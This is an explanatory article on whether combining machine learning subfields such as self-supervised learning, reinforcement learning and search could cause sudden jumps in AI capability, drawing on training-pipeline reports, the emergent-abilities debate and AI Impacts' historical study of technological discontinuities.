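# Whether combining machine learning subfields could produce sudden jumps in AI capability

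## The subfields of machine learning and the ways they are combined

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. It developed as a set of subfields, each with its own training signal or method and largely its own literature. Supervised learning, self-supervised learning, reinforcement learning (RL) and search are among the largest. The leading AI systems of 2026 combine several of them. A chatbot has typically learned from unlabelled text, then from worked examples, then from rewards, and some products also generate several answers and keep the best. Some researchers think the right combination could make AI systems abruptly more capable, while others expect every combination to appear in a weak version first, so that progress stays smooth.

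### What each subfield learns from

Supervised learning starts from pairs: an input x and the correct output y, usually the work of a human labeller, such as a photograph and the word "cat". The learner is nowadays almost always a neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, which assigns a probability to each possible output. Training changes the parameters so as to lower a prediction loss,

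L(θ) = − Σ log p(y | x; θ),

where the sum runs over all the pairs. The loss falls as the network puts more probability on the correct outputs. The trouble is the supply of labels. Simons Foundation's *Could Machines Learn Like Humans?*, the announcement of a lecture by the French computer scientist Yann LeCun, points out that the need for so many labelled samples makes the method practical only for certain tasks.

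Self-supervised learning removes the labeller. It hides part of the data and trains the network to predict that part from the rest. In a language model the hidden part is the next token, a word or fragment of a word. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, write the objective for a text x₀ … x_T as

J(θ) = Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁; θ),

which training makes as large as possible. Apart from the sign, this is the supervised loss with the text's own continuation in the place of the label, so any text will serve. The learning is passive, however. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, blame the fixed body of text for a mismatch between what the network has absorbed and the tasks it meets later. And nothing in the formula favours a true or useful continuation over a merely likely one.

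In reinforcement learning there is no correct output to copy. The program acts, and a number, the reward r, tells it how well the action turned out. For a language model with a question q and an output o of its own making, the objective is the expected reward,

J(θ) = E[ r(o) ], with o drawn from the network's own distribution π(o | q; θ).

Of the three objectives, only reinforcement learning's is defined in terms of results. It is also the least efficient, because the learner has to succeed by chance before that success can be reinforced. According to the Simons Foundation announcement, even simple tasks take a very large number of interactions, with many failures. In the talk *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) said that reinforcement learning without a model of the world worked in games but not really in the real world, though he said this before large language models existed.

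Search takes place when a program is used and involves no training signal. The program generates candidate moves or answers a₁ … a_N, scores each with some function V, and picks the one with the highest V(a). LeCun's slides describe planning similarly, as simulating the world and taking the action with the lowest predicted cost. The quality of the result depends on how accurate the scores are, and the number of candidates grows quickly. With 30 options at each step, looking ten steps ahead means 30¹⁰ sequences, about 590 trillion. Searching on one problem also doesn't help with the next unless the program learns from what it found.

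### From separate literatures to a shared architecture

In 2016, LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, used a cake to show how the kinds of learning might fit together, an early and often repeated analogy. He presented it at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the field's main conference. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), the bulk of the cake was unsupervised learning, the icing was supervised learning and the cherry was RL. In 2019 he relabelled the bulk "self-supervised learning". The abstract of the 2016 talk, NeurIPS's *Predictive Learning*, states that he would also argue that predictive models of the world are a necessary component of planning and of one branch of RL.

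The proportions came from a rough count of information. In his slides, LeCun put the training signal at a few bits for some samples in RL, 10 to 10,000 bits per sample in supervised learning, and millions of bits per sample in prediction, though he warned that the bits from prediction are unreliable. RL researchers objected to the size of their share. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, responded with an image of a cake covered in cherries. Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley showed the image at the 2017 conference, alongside a method that gets a reward even from failures by treating whatever happened as if it had been the goal.

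*The ongoing consolidation in AI is incredible*, posted by kywch, reproduces a December 2021 Twitter thread by Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla. Karpathy recalled that about a decade earlier, vision, speech, natural language and RL had been "completely separate". Researchers could hardly read papers from other areas, and their approaches often did not involve machine learning at all. He observed that over the previous two years, the networks in all these areas had started to look identical. Nearly everyone now used the transformer, a 2017 design in which every element of the input exchanges information with every other. The input could be words, patches of an image, pieces of speech, or the states, actions and rewards of an RL problem, so researchers could "copy paste" improvements from one area to the next.

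Quanta Magazine's *Will Transformers Take Over Artificial Intelligence?*, from March 2022, describes how researchers extended the transformer from language to vision. Alexey Dosovitskiy and his colleagues at Google cut each image into squares, by default 16 pixels on a side, treated each square as a token, and processed the tokens with an almost unchanged version of the 2017 transformer design. The network classified images with over 90% accuracy. But the article also reports that the transformer needs more computing power before it outperforms older designs, and that the best image classifier at the start of 2022 was a hybrid of old and new designs.

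Karpathy's list mixes kinds of data (vision, speech and language) with a kind of training signal (RL). The architectures used in these areas had merged by 2021, but a network that classifies images and a network that plays a game can share a design down to the last layer and still learn from different objectives.

### Four ways of combining

The simplest combination is one architecture for many kinds of data. DeepMind's Gato (2022), for example, was a single transformer that captioned images, played video games and moved a robot arm. Developers can also train the same parameters on several objectives in sequence, as they do with every large chatbot, which learns first from prediction and later from reward. Or they can combine learning with search when the system is used. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, neural networks proposed and evaluated moves to guide a search. Finally, developers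 can leave the models unchanged and add a harness, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act. For example, a harness can let a coding assistant run its own programs and read the error messages.

These routes differ in cost and in who can take them. A new training sequence for a leading model takes months and a large cluster of processors. A new harness requires no training, so anyone with access to a model can try one, and gains can appear between model releases. Search falls in the middle, since it needs a reliable way to score candidates and multiplies the computing cost of every answer.

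### How developers train a language model

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public account of a training sequence. It comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, which published the data, code and intermediate versions of the models for every stage. The stages for the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, were as follows.

| Stage | Material | Subfield | Time |
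|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code | Self-supervised learning | about 44 days |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens, richer in mathematics, code and instructions | Self-supervised learning | 1.5 days |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens with many long documents | Self-supervised learning | 1 day |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with model answers | Supervised learning | 2 days |
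| Preference tuning | Pairs of a better and a worse answer | Supervised learning, from comparisons | 18 hours of computing, spread over several days |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts, with a score for each attempt | Reinforcement learning | 5 days, later 21 more |

The first three stages produce the base model, a language model before any reinforcement learning. A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) had to put eight worked examples before each test question to get usable answers from their base model. Supervised fine-tuning fixes this by training the model on prompts paired with good answers, using the same next-token loss as before.

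Reinforcement learning follows, most often in the form of outcome-reward RL, which rewards an attempt only for its final result (many papers call it RL with verifiable rewards). The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, has the model write several attempts at one problem, scores each, and computes for attempt i the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).

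The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two attempts out of eight are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight fail, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This kind of training produced reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

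Commercial sequences are more elaborate. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes how the Chinese company pretrained on 32 to 33 trillion tokens, then trained separate specialists for mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, each by supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. When answers can't be checked simply, the model grades attempts against a written rubric, and RL also trains it to grade. A single final model then learns from all the specialists at once. It writes its own answers, as in RL, and shifts its token probabilities toward those of the specialists, as in supervised learning. This step, called on-policy distillation, replaced the mixed RL stage used for the company's previous model.

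Tool use comes last, and it doesn't belong to any one subfield of machine learning. DeepSeek-V4 writes a block of text in a fixed format that names a tool and its settings. The harness, the software that runs the model, then runs the tool and returns the result. The model keeps its earlier reasoning across these calls, up to a limit of a million tokens. DeepSeek-AI warns that some harnesses return tool results as user messages, and that the model may then lose the benefit of keeping its reasoning. The same parameters can therefore perform differently in different harnesses.

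The cake analogy closely matches the volume of data used at each stage. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining for the smaller Olmo 3 model, 150 billion of midtraining, and 45 billion for everything afterwards, the last of these being less than 1% of the total. The upper layers account for a larger share of training time, about nine of the 56 days for the larger model, although that figure includes repeated runs to find good settings and excludes the 21 days of RL that came after the first release.

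### Papers that blur the stages

The stages of training are already becoming less distinct, partly because of midtraining, which keeps the next-token objective but moves the data toward the tasks later used in RL, as Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) explain in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the purpose of midtraining is to instil habits such as checking and backtracking, which RL then amplifies. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), the most capable models now all include such a stage. Its recipe adds a small share of recorded agent sessions to a large body of software-engineering data. On the larger of two test models, this raised the score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, from 11.7 to 15.7 after identical fine-tuning. *MidTool* (2026) moves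 tool-use training to midtraining as well. A 2026 base model may therefore have trained on many examples of agent behaviour before RL begins, which complicates comparisons of models before and after RL.

Other researchers have carried RL itself into pretraining. The two objectives are closer than they look. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) treats next-token prediction as a decision process and finds a reward hidden in the standard loss. The algebra is short. Let the model "act" by choosing a token a with probability p(a), and let the reward be 1/p(a) if a is the token that really comes next and zero otherwise. The expected RL update is then

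Σₐ p(a) · r(a) · ∇ log p(a) = ∇ log p(correct token),

which is exactly the update of ordinary pretraining. The practical difference is that pretraining already has the right token in hand, whereas an RL learner must happen to choose it.

Dong and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and two Chinese universities, applied reinforcement learning to next-token prediction. Their model writes a chain of reasoning before it predicts a token, and earns a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 if it does not. On the hardest tokens, accuracy rose from 20.4% to 23.8%, about the level of a model more than twice the size. The name "pre-training" is somewhat generous, because the experiment began with a model that had already learned to reason, and its text consisted of 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions.

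Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, make the first of those objections themselves and start from models without that head start. Their reward for a thought c is the amount by which it improves the prediction of the next token x:

r(c) = log p(x | context, c) − log p̄(x | context),

where p̄ is a slightly older copy of the network that predicts without thinking. This gives a graded reward at any position in any text, with no answer key. On a base model of 1.7 billion parameters, the average over a set of mathematics and science tests went from 30.3 to 36.0, against 30.9 for ordinary pretraining on the same text, and a lead of about three points survived identical fine-tuning and RL. On a 12-billion-parameter model the first gain was far larger, from 42.8 to 61.3. Later training closed much of that gap, and on one of two science averages it reversed the order, 64.8 against 66.9.

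In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Tencent reward a model for predicting the next sentence, using a second model to judge whether the prediction matches the meaning of the actual sentence. A 4-billion-parameter model improved from 31.3 to 39.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. It first needed supervised fine-tuning to be able to follow the instruction, so the new method keeps the old order of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

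Bansal and colleagues tested how early RL can begin by applying it to versions of a 1-billion-parameter model saved while it was trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens. After only 4 billion tokens, RL raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from about 2% to about 18%. Some of these early runs failed to improve, depending on the random seed, and the reported figures come from the successful ones. RL was less effective on competition problems. Bansal and colleagues also averaged the updates from supervised fine-tuning and RL within each training step. Among the methods that used one worked solution per problem, this gave the best pass@32, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 32 attempts. Tan and colleagues applied RL updates with the question removed, and performance collapsed after about 150 steps. A version that only penalises wrong answers worked well as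 a warm-up for ordinary RL, and the two together averaged 57.5 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 55.8 for GRPO alone.

All these RL experiments used models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, and most measured performance on mathematics. DeepSeek-V4, which has up to 1.6 trillion parameters, still uses RL only after pretraining. It is unknown whether the newer mixtures would gain as much at that size, and small experiments have already shown both large early gains and gains that later training eroded. The question is whether combining subfields, in any of the four ways, can raise AI capability far above its past trend in a single step, or whether each combination starts out weak and improves gradually enough to stay within the trend.

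## What counts as a sudden jump, and how rare jumps have been

A workable definition of a sudden jump comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop. According to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a jump, or discontinuity, occurs when a single advance pushes a measure well above the level that past progress would lead one to expect. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person at most mental work.) The size of the jump is the number of years that progress at the old rate would have needed to produce the same gain, less the years that actually passed:

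size = (new value − last value) / (earlier progress per year) − (years since the last value).

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* uses an invented example to show how it calculates the size of a jump. A measure stands at 600 units and has grown by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new device takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a jump of 95 years. Without this subtraction, if a measure stood still for a century and then caught up with its trend in one step, that step would count as a huge jump. Where past growth was exponential, the calculation uses percentage growth instead of units per year.

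AI Impacts uses computer chess to illustrate a sudden jump. The Swedish Chess Computer Association played programs against one another on standard hardware and published Elo ratings, in which the gap between two programs predicts how often one beats the other. The best program's year-end rating rose from 1631 in 1984 to 2935 in 2007, or about 57 points a year. It then rose 303 points in one year, to 3238 in 2008. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 5.3 years, which fits AI Impacts' description of the jump as a bit over five years of progress, though that description dates it to 2007. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* dates the jump to 2008 and puts it at four years, about what remains after subtracting the year that passed. Part of the gain came from hardware. The association moved some programs to a faster computer just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, and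 the average program on the list gained 120 points. Without those points, Deep Rybka 3 would have been only about two years ahead of the trend.

### Fast growth, new slopes and first appearances

People also call progress sudden when it is fast or takes little calendar time, but neither requires a jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), the main summary of AI Impacts' historical research, reports that the maximum intensity of artificial light grew by an average of 90% a year for 65 years from the 1940s. At that rate a quantity multiplies about 600-fold in a decade, but no year in the decade is a jump, because growth was just as fast the year before.

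If AI improves steadily but very fast, people may have too little time to react even though no single step breaks the trend. A jump would at least serve as a warning, though perhaps a late one. If progress is steady and slow, people may get used to each change and fail to notice how far AI has come. A jump is the most likely way for a company or government to gain a lead that nobody can close, because under steady progress its rivals usually have systems almost as good.

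A change of slope is a lasting change in the rate of progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives a clear example, the printing press. The number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the press and every 43 years after it, but no single data point stood far outside the already uneven trend. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump, though she describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress afterwards.

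When a measure rises from zero, there is no earlier rate of progress to divide the jump by. The number of Xootr scooters in the world, an example from AI Impacts, rose from zero on the first day of production and so made infinitely many years of progress at once. AI Impacts leaves such jumps out of its count because every measure that starts at zero has one. A new AI test on which every earlier model scored zero presents the same problem. The remedy is to use a broader measure with a longer history. For example, a machine that could transform the economy should also show up in the ability to turn resources into profit, which people have tracked for a long time.

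A popular product launch also does not count as a jump in capability, even if the number of users leaps. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so one new system can soon run on millions of machines. AI Impacts compares this to a new audio player. Each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse, so the quality of music playback in the world hardly changes, and people switch gradually because they already have a player that works. Mass distribution can amplify a jump that has already happened in the underlying technology, but AI Impacts sees no way for it to create one.

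### How a test can create an apparent jump

Suppose a task has 50 steps, and a model must get every one right. If it gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes the task with probability p⁵⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.92 | 1.5% |
| 0.94 | 4.5% |
| 0.96 | 13% |
| 0.98 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 60% |

A researcher who sees only the right-hand column will report that the model could not do the task and then, a few versions later, could, although the left-hand column shows no such jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the mechanism more generally. It supposes that a model's underlying score z grows slowly with its size s, for instance as z = a log s + b, with individual results scattered around z, and that the benchmark records only whether a result exceeds a pass mark τ. The published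 figure is then the probability of exceeding τ, which stays near zero while z is well below τ and climbs quickly as z approaches and passes it.

The rise is still real. For anyone who needs all 50 steps done, a system that nearly always failed now works more often than not. But someone tracking accuracy per step could have predicted the change, unlike someone tracking only completed tasks.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

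Researchers have disagreed about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Size here means the computing power used in training or the number of parameters. On tasks that need such an ability, models do no better than random guessing up to some size and then do much better.

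In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that emergent abilities might be a mirage caused by the choice of measure. Exact match, for example, gives no credit for an answer wrong by one digit. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the sharp rises appear under all-or-nothing scores, while the probability the model assigns to the correct tokens improves smoothly and predictably with size.

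Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, put this reply to a direct test. They took versions of models saved during training and compared their pretraining loss with their performance on MMLU and C-Eval, two large collections of multiple-choice exam questions. Besides accuracy they used two continuous measures. One was the probability the model gave to the right answer. The other was the Brier score,

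(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ)²,

where ŷᵢⱼ is the probability the model gives to option j of question i, and yᵢⱼ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest. If the jump had come only from all-or-nothing marking, it should have vanished under both. It didn't. All three measures showed the improvement only once the loss had dropped below a certain threshold. Du and colleagues therefore proposed to define emergence by loss instead of size: an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

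Even loss does not fully predict what a model can do. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, cites later evidence that two models that predict text equally well can differ dramatically in ability on data unlike their training data.

Chance can also affect whether a capability appears to jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes an experiment with many models trained on addition and tested on longer sums than they had practised. Models of the same size, differing only in random seed, fell into a group that did well and a group that did badly. A curve drawn with one model per size looks smooth if successive models happen to come from the same group, and sudden if one comes from the bad group and the next from the good. A developer who trains only one model of each size cannot tell whether successive models come from the same group.

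*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) looks for the cause of sudden abilities inside the network. A transformer's attention heads determine which other tokens the network draws on when it processes a given token. By intervening on a small set of these heads, the researchers could bring out an ability before the model had acquired it by itself. This is evidence that the network really changes and that the jump is not just a product of the scoring rule. The paper also discusses a hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues that a model learns many small skills abruptly but at different times, so its overall progress is smooth.

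The recent reviews take a middle position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases but not all, since researchers have also found sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in the internal workings of a model during a single training run. Which changes in behaviour reflect a change in mechanism is still unknown. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise holds that some emergence is a mirage and some is not, depending on the task and on how the model learns. Some of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), several studies call an ability emergent merely because nobody explicitly trained the model for it, whether or not it appeared suddenly. The same paper mentions that some cases could be explained by larger models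 getting predictably better at using examples in a prompt, and by further training that makes them better at following instructions.

Resolving the dispute over emergent abilities would only partly settle whether AI capability as a whole can jump. The curves in these papers plot performance against model size or training loss, whereas AI Impacts measures jumps over calendar time. A sharp rise with model size becomes a jump over time only if developers pass the critical size between one release and the next, and if no other method has already reached the same performance. Emergent abilities are also usually specific to single tasks, and a sudden gain on one task barely changes an average over hundreds.

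### Ten large jumps in technological history

AI Impacts looked for jumps across the history of technology to estimate how often to expect them, before considering anything special about AI. It collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a cash bounty and searching for images of abrupt-looking graphs. From these it chose cases that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which it could find data, ending up with 38 trends (the opening of Grace's summary gives 37, but its closing list gives 38). For each data point, the researchers estimated the earlier rate of progress, nearly always as a straight line or an exponential, and calculated how many years ahead of that trend the point was. They called a jump large if it was at least a hundred years ahead, and robust if it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

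Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

| Event | Measure | Size in years | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 | First of five record pyramids in about a century |
| SS Great Eastern | Ship size | About 400 | The ambition of one engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Cable replaced ships |
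| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | New cable, eight years after the first failed |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | Aircraft gained enough range |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest span | Over 100 | New theory allowed a thinner deck |
| Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 | Germany wanted a weapon to frighten Paris |
| Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 | New source of energy |
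| First intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets gained enough range |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 | New class of material |

The transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. In 1919 Alcock and Brown crossed in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed didn't count toward the Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Once they could, the record reflected years of improvement in speed all at once. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had been able to cross the ocean at its top speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

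The missile of 1957 is a similar case. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must start out extremely fast to cover the distance, at about 7,000 knots for the shortest Atlantic crossing. Any ballistic missile that crossed the ocean at that time was therefore bound to beat the aircraft record by a wide margin. Grace points out that an observer who followed rockets separately could have predicted this jump, because rockets were improving faster than aircraft and would eventually have the range.

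The jump in explosive power from nuclear weapons had a different cause. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT per unit of weight to twice its power. The early nuclear bombs had about 4,500 times the power of TNT by the same measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the gap mainly to nuclear reactions releasing far more energy than chemical ones, and less to the chain reaction, the part that involves a threshold.

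Grace does not sort the ten events by whether they combined existing techniques, and her case histories contain no clear instance of two techniques that achieved far more together than separately. The closest is the second telegraph, whose cable was about twice as heavy as the first and was laid by the Great Eastern, a ship also on the list. But other ships had managed to lay the first cable, so Grace doubts that the project strictly needed so large a ship. Alcock and Brown flew a modified wartime bomber, which was more an adaptation of one technique than a combination of two. Grace also asks whether a trend becomes smoother when it depends on more parts. If so, the top speed of cars would be less jumpy than the power of engines, which would in turn be less jumpy than the energy density of fuel. She finds the idea intuitive but notes that the eight trends closest to basic physics were not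 especially jumpy. If the intuition is right, AI systems with many components should improve more smoothly than any one component.

### How rare jumps are

Of the 38 trends, 12 had at least one large, robust jump. Averaged across the trends, such jumps occurred about once per thousand years of data, but they accounted for 14% of all progress. AI Impacts had earlier called the base rate of jumps extremely low. After the full study, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

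Many famous inventions weren't among the jumps the study found. Penicillin caused no jump in American deaths from syphilis, partly because the treatment it replaced already worked. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the early data are too poor to support a firm conclusion. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-labelling contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of earlier entrants. Image labelling and chess were the only two AI trends in the study, and neither contained a jump of ten years or more.

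The number of large jumps depends heavily on what is measured. AI Impacts (2015), in a later revision of the same investigation, separates features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures of how well the product does its main job. The 16 trends in product features averaged 2.0 large jumps each, while the six trends in product performance had none. The Great Eastern illustrates why. Brunel could build a ship far larger than any other, but its holds were never full and it lost money for years. A single AI benchmark may resemble a feature, because a developer can raise the score by concentrating on it, while general usefulness is closer to performance. Six trends are weak evidence, but they suggest that jumps are less likely in the measures that matter most.

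AI Impacts deliberately looked for jumps, so it treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar trends. The data for early periods are thin, and the researchers had to judge what each trend was. The ship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes grew exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they followed the same faster-than-exponential curve as warships. Land-speed records show no ten-year jumps when measured against a single straight line, but four when the record is divided into several periods. Other cases hardly depend on such choices. For example, nuclear weapons were more than 3,000 years ahead even if the earlier trend is treated as linear.

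The measure also suits old technologies better than new ones. Many of the trends tracked for language models are only a few years long, so a ten-year jump would exceed all the progress made since the trend began. A two-year jump in such a field could matter a great deal, but it would not have counted in the study.

### The choice of measure

Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of AI Impacts' method because they show a jump in energy per weight but no clear jump in energy per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that a bomb of 1945 or 1946 cost about $16,800 to manufacture per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, while TNT cost about $10,500 per ton in 1920. Spreading the cost of the Manhattan Project over the nine bombs built by 1946 raises the bomb figure to $111,000. AI Impacts warns that these estimates are rough and that it lacks the earlier price data to measure a jump, but the estimates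 don't suggest that the first bombs were cheaper than ordinary explosives.

*The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a post on an online forum, accepts similar cost figures but still regards nuclear weapons as the strongest case for a jump in any technology. It argues that inventors had no intermediate explosive to discover, because there are only a few kinds of potential energy and the gap between chemical and nuclear energy is huge. Commenters objected to using cost as the measure. One pointed out that conventional bombing on the same scale took an entire campaign, while a nuclear attack took one aircraft, and proposed measuring the time needed to destroy a target instead. Others replied that even the military advantage came gradually, since the United States had few bombs in the late 1940s and slow aircraft to carry them.

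*Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, an essay on AI Impacts' blog, argues that the first version of a new technology is almost always terrible, with nuclear weapons as the clearest exception. A commenter objected that for any invention one can find some measure, over some period, on which it looks like a smooth continuation of the past, so the claim that progress is smooth can never be proven wrong. The opposite claim has the same weakness, because anyone can construct a measure that jumps. AI Impacts tries to guard against this by excluding measures that nobody cares about, such as seltzer deliveries to one street, but people can still choose among the remaining measures after the event. A prediction about jumps in AI can be proven wrong only if it names the measure and the past trend in advance. The measure could be a combined benchmark score, such as the Epoch Capabilities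 Index, or the length of task a model can complete.

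## The argument that combining subfields produces jumps

The argument for expecting a jump from combining subfields has four premises:

1. Each subfield supplies an ability that the others lack.
2. A system's weakest ability holds down its overall performance.
3. The parts mature separately, so joining them is one step.
4. Nobody is already using a weaker version of the combination.

If all four are true, strong parts can exist for years without anyone seeing what they could do together, and the first system to combine them will perform far above the trend. Unlike most predictions of sudden progress, this argument does not require a breakthrough in any subfield.

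The conclusion does not follow if any premise is false. Combining two subfields that supplied the same ability would add little. If a strong ability could make up for a weak one, the system would have performed well before the weak one improved. If developers had to adjust the parts to one another over many versions, each version would bring some of the gain. If a weaker version of the system were already in use, it would have raised the trend, and the better version would add only the difference.

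### Multiplying and averaging

Suppose a task draws on five abilities, each scored between 0 and 1, and succeeds only if all five do their part. If they fail independently of one another, the chance of success is

P = a₁ × a₂ × a₃ × a₄ × a₅.

When four abilities score 0.9 and one scores 0.1, P is 0.066. Raising the weak ability to 0.9 increases P ninefold, to 0.59. If performance were the average of the five scores, the same improvement would raise it only from 0.74 to 0.90. The table also includes a stricter rule, under which performance equals the lowest score.

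| Rule | Fifth ability at 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 0.066 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The size of the jump, in years of earlier progress, depends on the trend. Suppose performance had been growing by 30% a year and the improved system came out one year after the previous one. A ninefold gain equals 8.4 years of such growth, so the jump would be 7.4 years. Under averaging, the gain equals about nine months of growth, which is less than the year that passed, so there would be no jump.

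Multiplying the abilities does not by itself produce a jump, however. With the other four fixed at 0.9, P rises in a straight line as the fifth improves, by 0.066 for every 0.1. A developer who improved the fifth ability by 0.1 a year would take eight years to raise P from 0.066 to 0.59. P jumps only if the fifth ability goes from weak to nearly complete all at once. The formula also implies that the jump is larger if this happens later, after the other abilities have improved. Raising the fifth ability from 0.1 to 0.9 adds only 0.05 to P when the others are at 0.5, but 0.52 when they are at 0.9.

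Economists know the multiplying rule from Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), which describes production as a set of tasks in which a mistake in any one can spoil the result. The name refers to the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, output rises steeply with skill, and highly skilled workers end up working together, because a careful worker is worth most where nobody else is likely to ruin the product. Kremer used this to help explain large differences in income between countries. If AI works the same way, a new ability is worth most to the developer whose other components are already good.

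Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, looked for the same effect in a small neural network. They trained a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, on 5,000 pictures of simple shapes that varied in shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). The network saw only some of the eight combinations during training and then had to draw the others, which required it to change shape, colour and size separately and to combine these skills. It first memorised the training pictures, then learned to draw new combinations, beginning with those closest to what it had seen. The ability to combine the skills appeared suddenly, which Okawa and colleagues think happened because it depends on the product of the component skills.

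The scoring method guarantees part of this result. Three classifiers judged the shape, colour and size of each picture, and the score was the product of the probabilities they gave to the right answers. With only three factors, the product accelerates but does not jump. If all three probabilities rise evenly from 0.5 to 0.9, it goes from 0.13 to 0.22, 0.34, 0.51 and 0.73. A sharper rise would require at least one of the component skills to improve quickly. Okawa and colleagues compare their network to the mice and fruit flies used in neuroscience, and warn that findings from it may not transfer to large models. However, they show a similar failure in Stable Diffusion, a large public image generator. It could draw lizards in unusual colours but struggled to do the same with pandas, and changed the background or the lighting instead.

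### Ways around a weak ability

A weak ability holds a system back only if nothing can substitute for it. *The O-Ring Theory* also depends on this condition. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *O-Ring Theory*, one of the model's two crucial assumptions is that several low-skill workers can't replace one high-skill worker.

AI developers can often get around that assumption with search, in which the system makes many attempts and keeps one that works. Suppose the weak ability succeeds one time in ten, and the system can recognise a success. Ten independent attempts then produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.65. Replacing 0.1 with 0.65 raises the chance of completing the whole task from 0.066 to 0.43, without any new ability. Later raising the weak ability to 0.9 would improve on this by a factor of 1.4 instead of nine. Search fails when nothing can check the attempts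 or when they all fail for the same reason, so the argument for a jump is stronger for such tasks.

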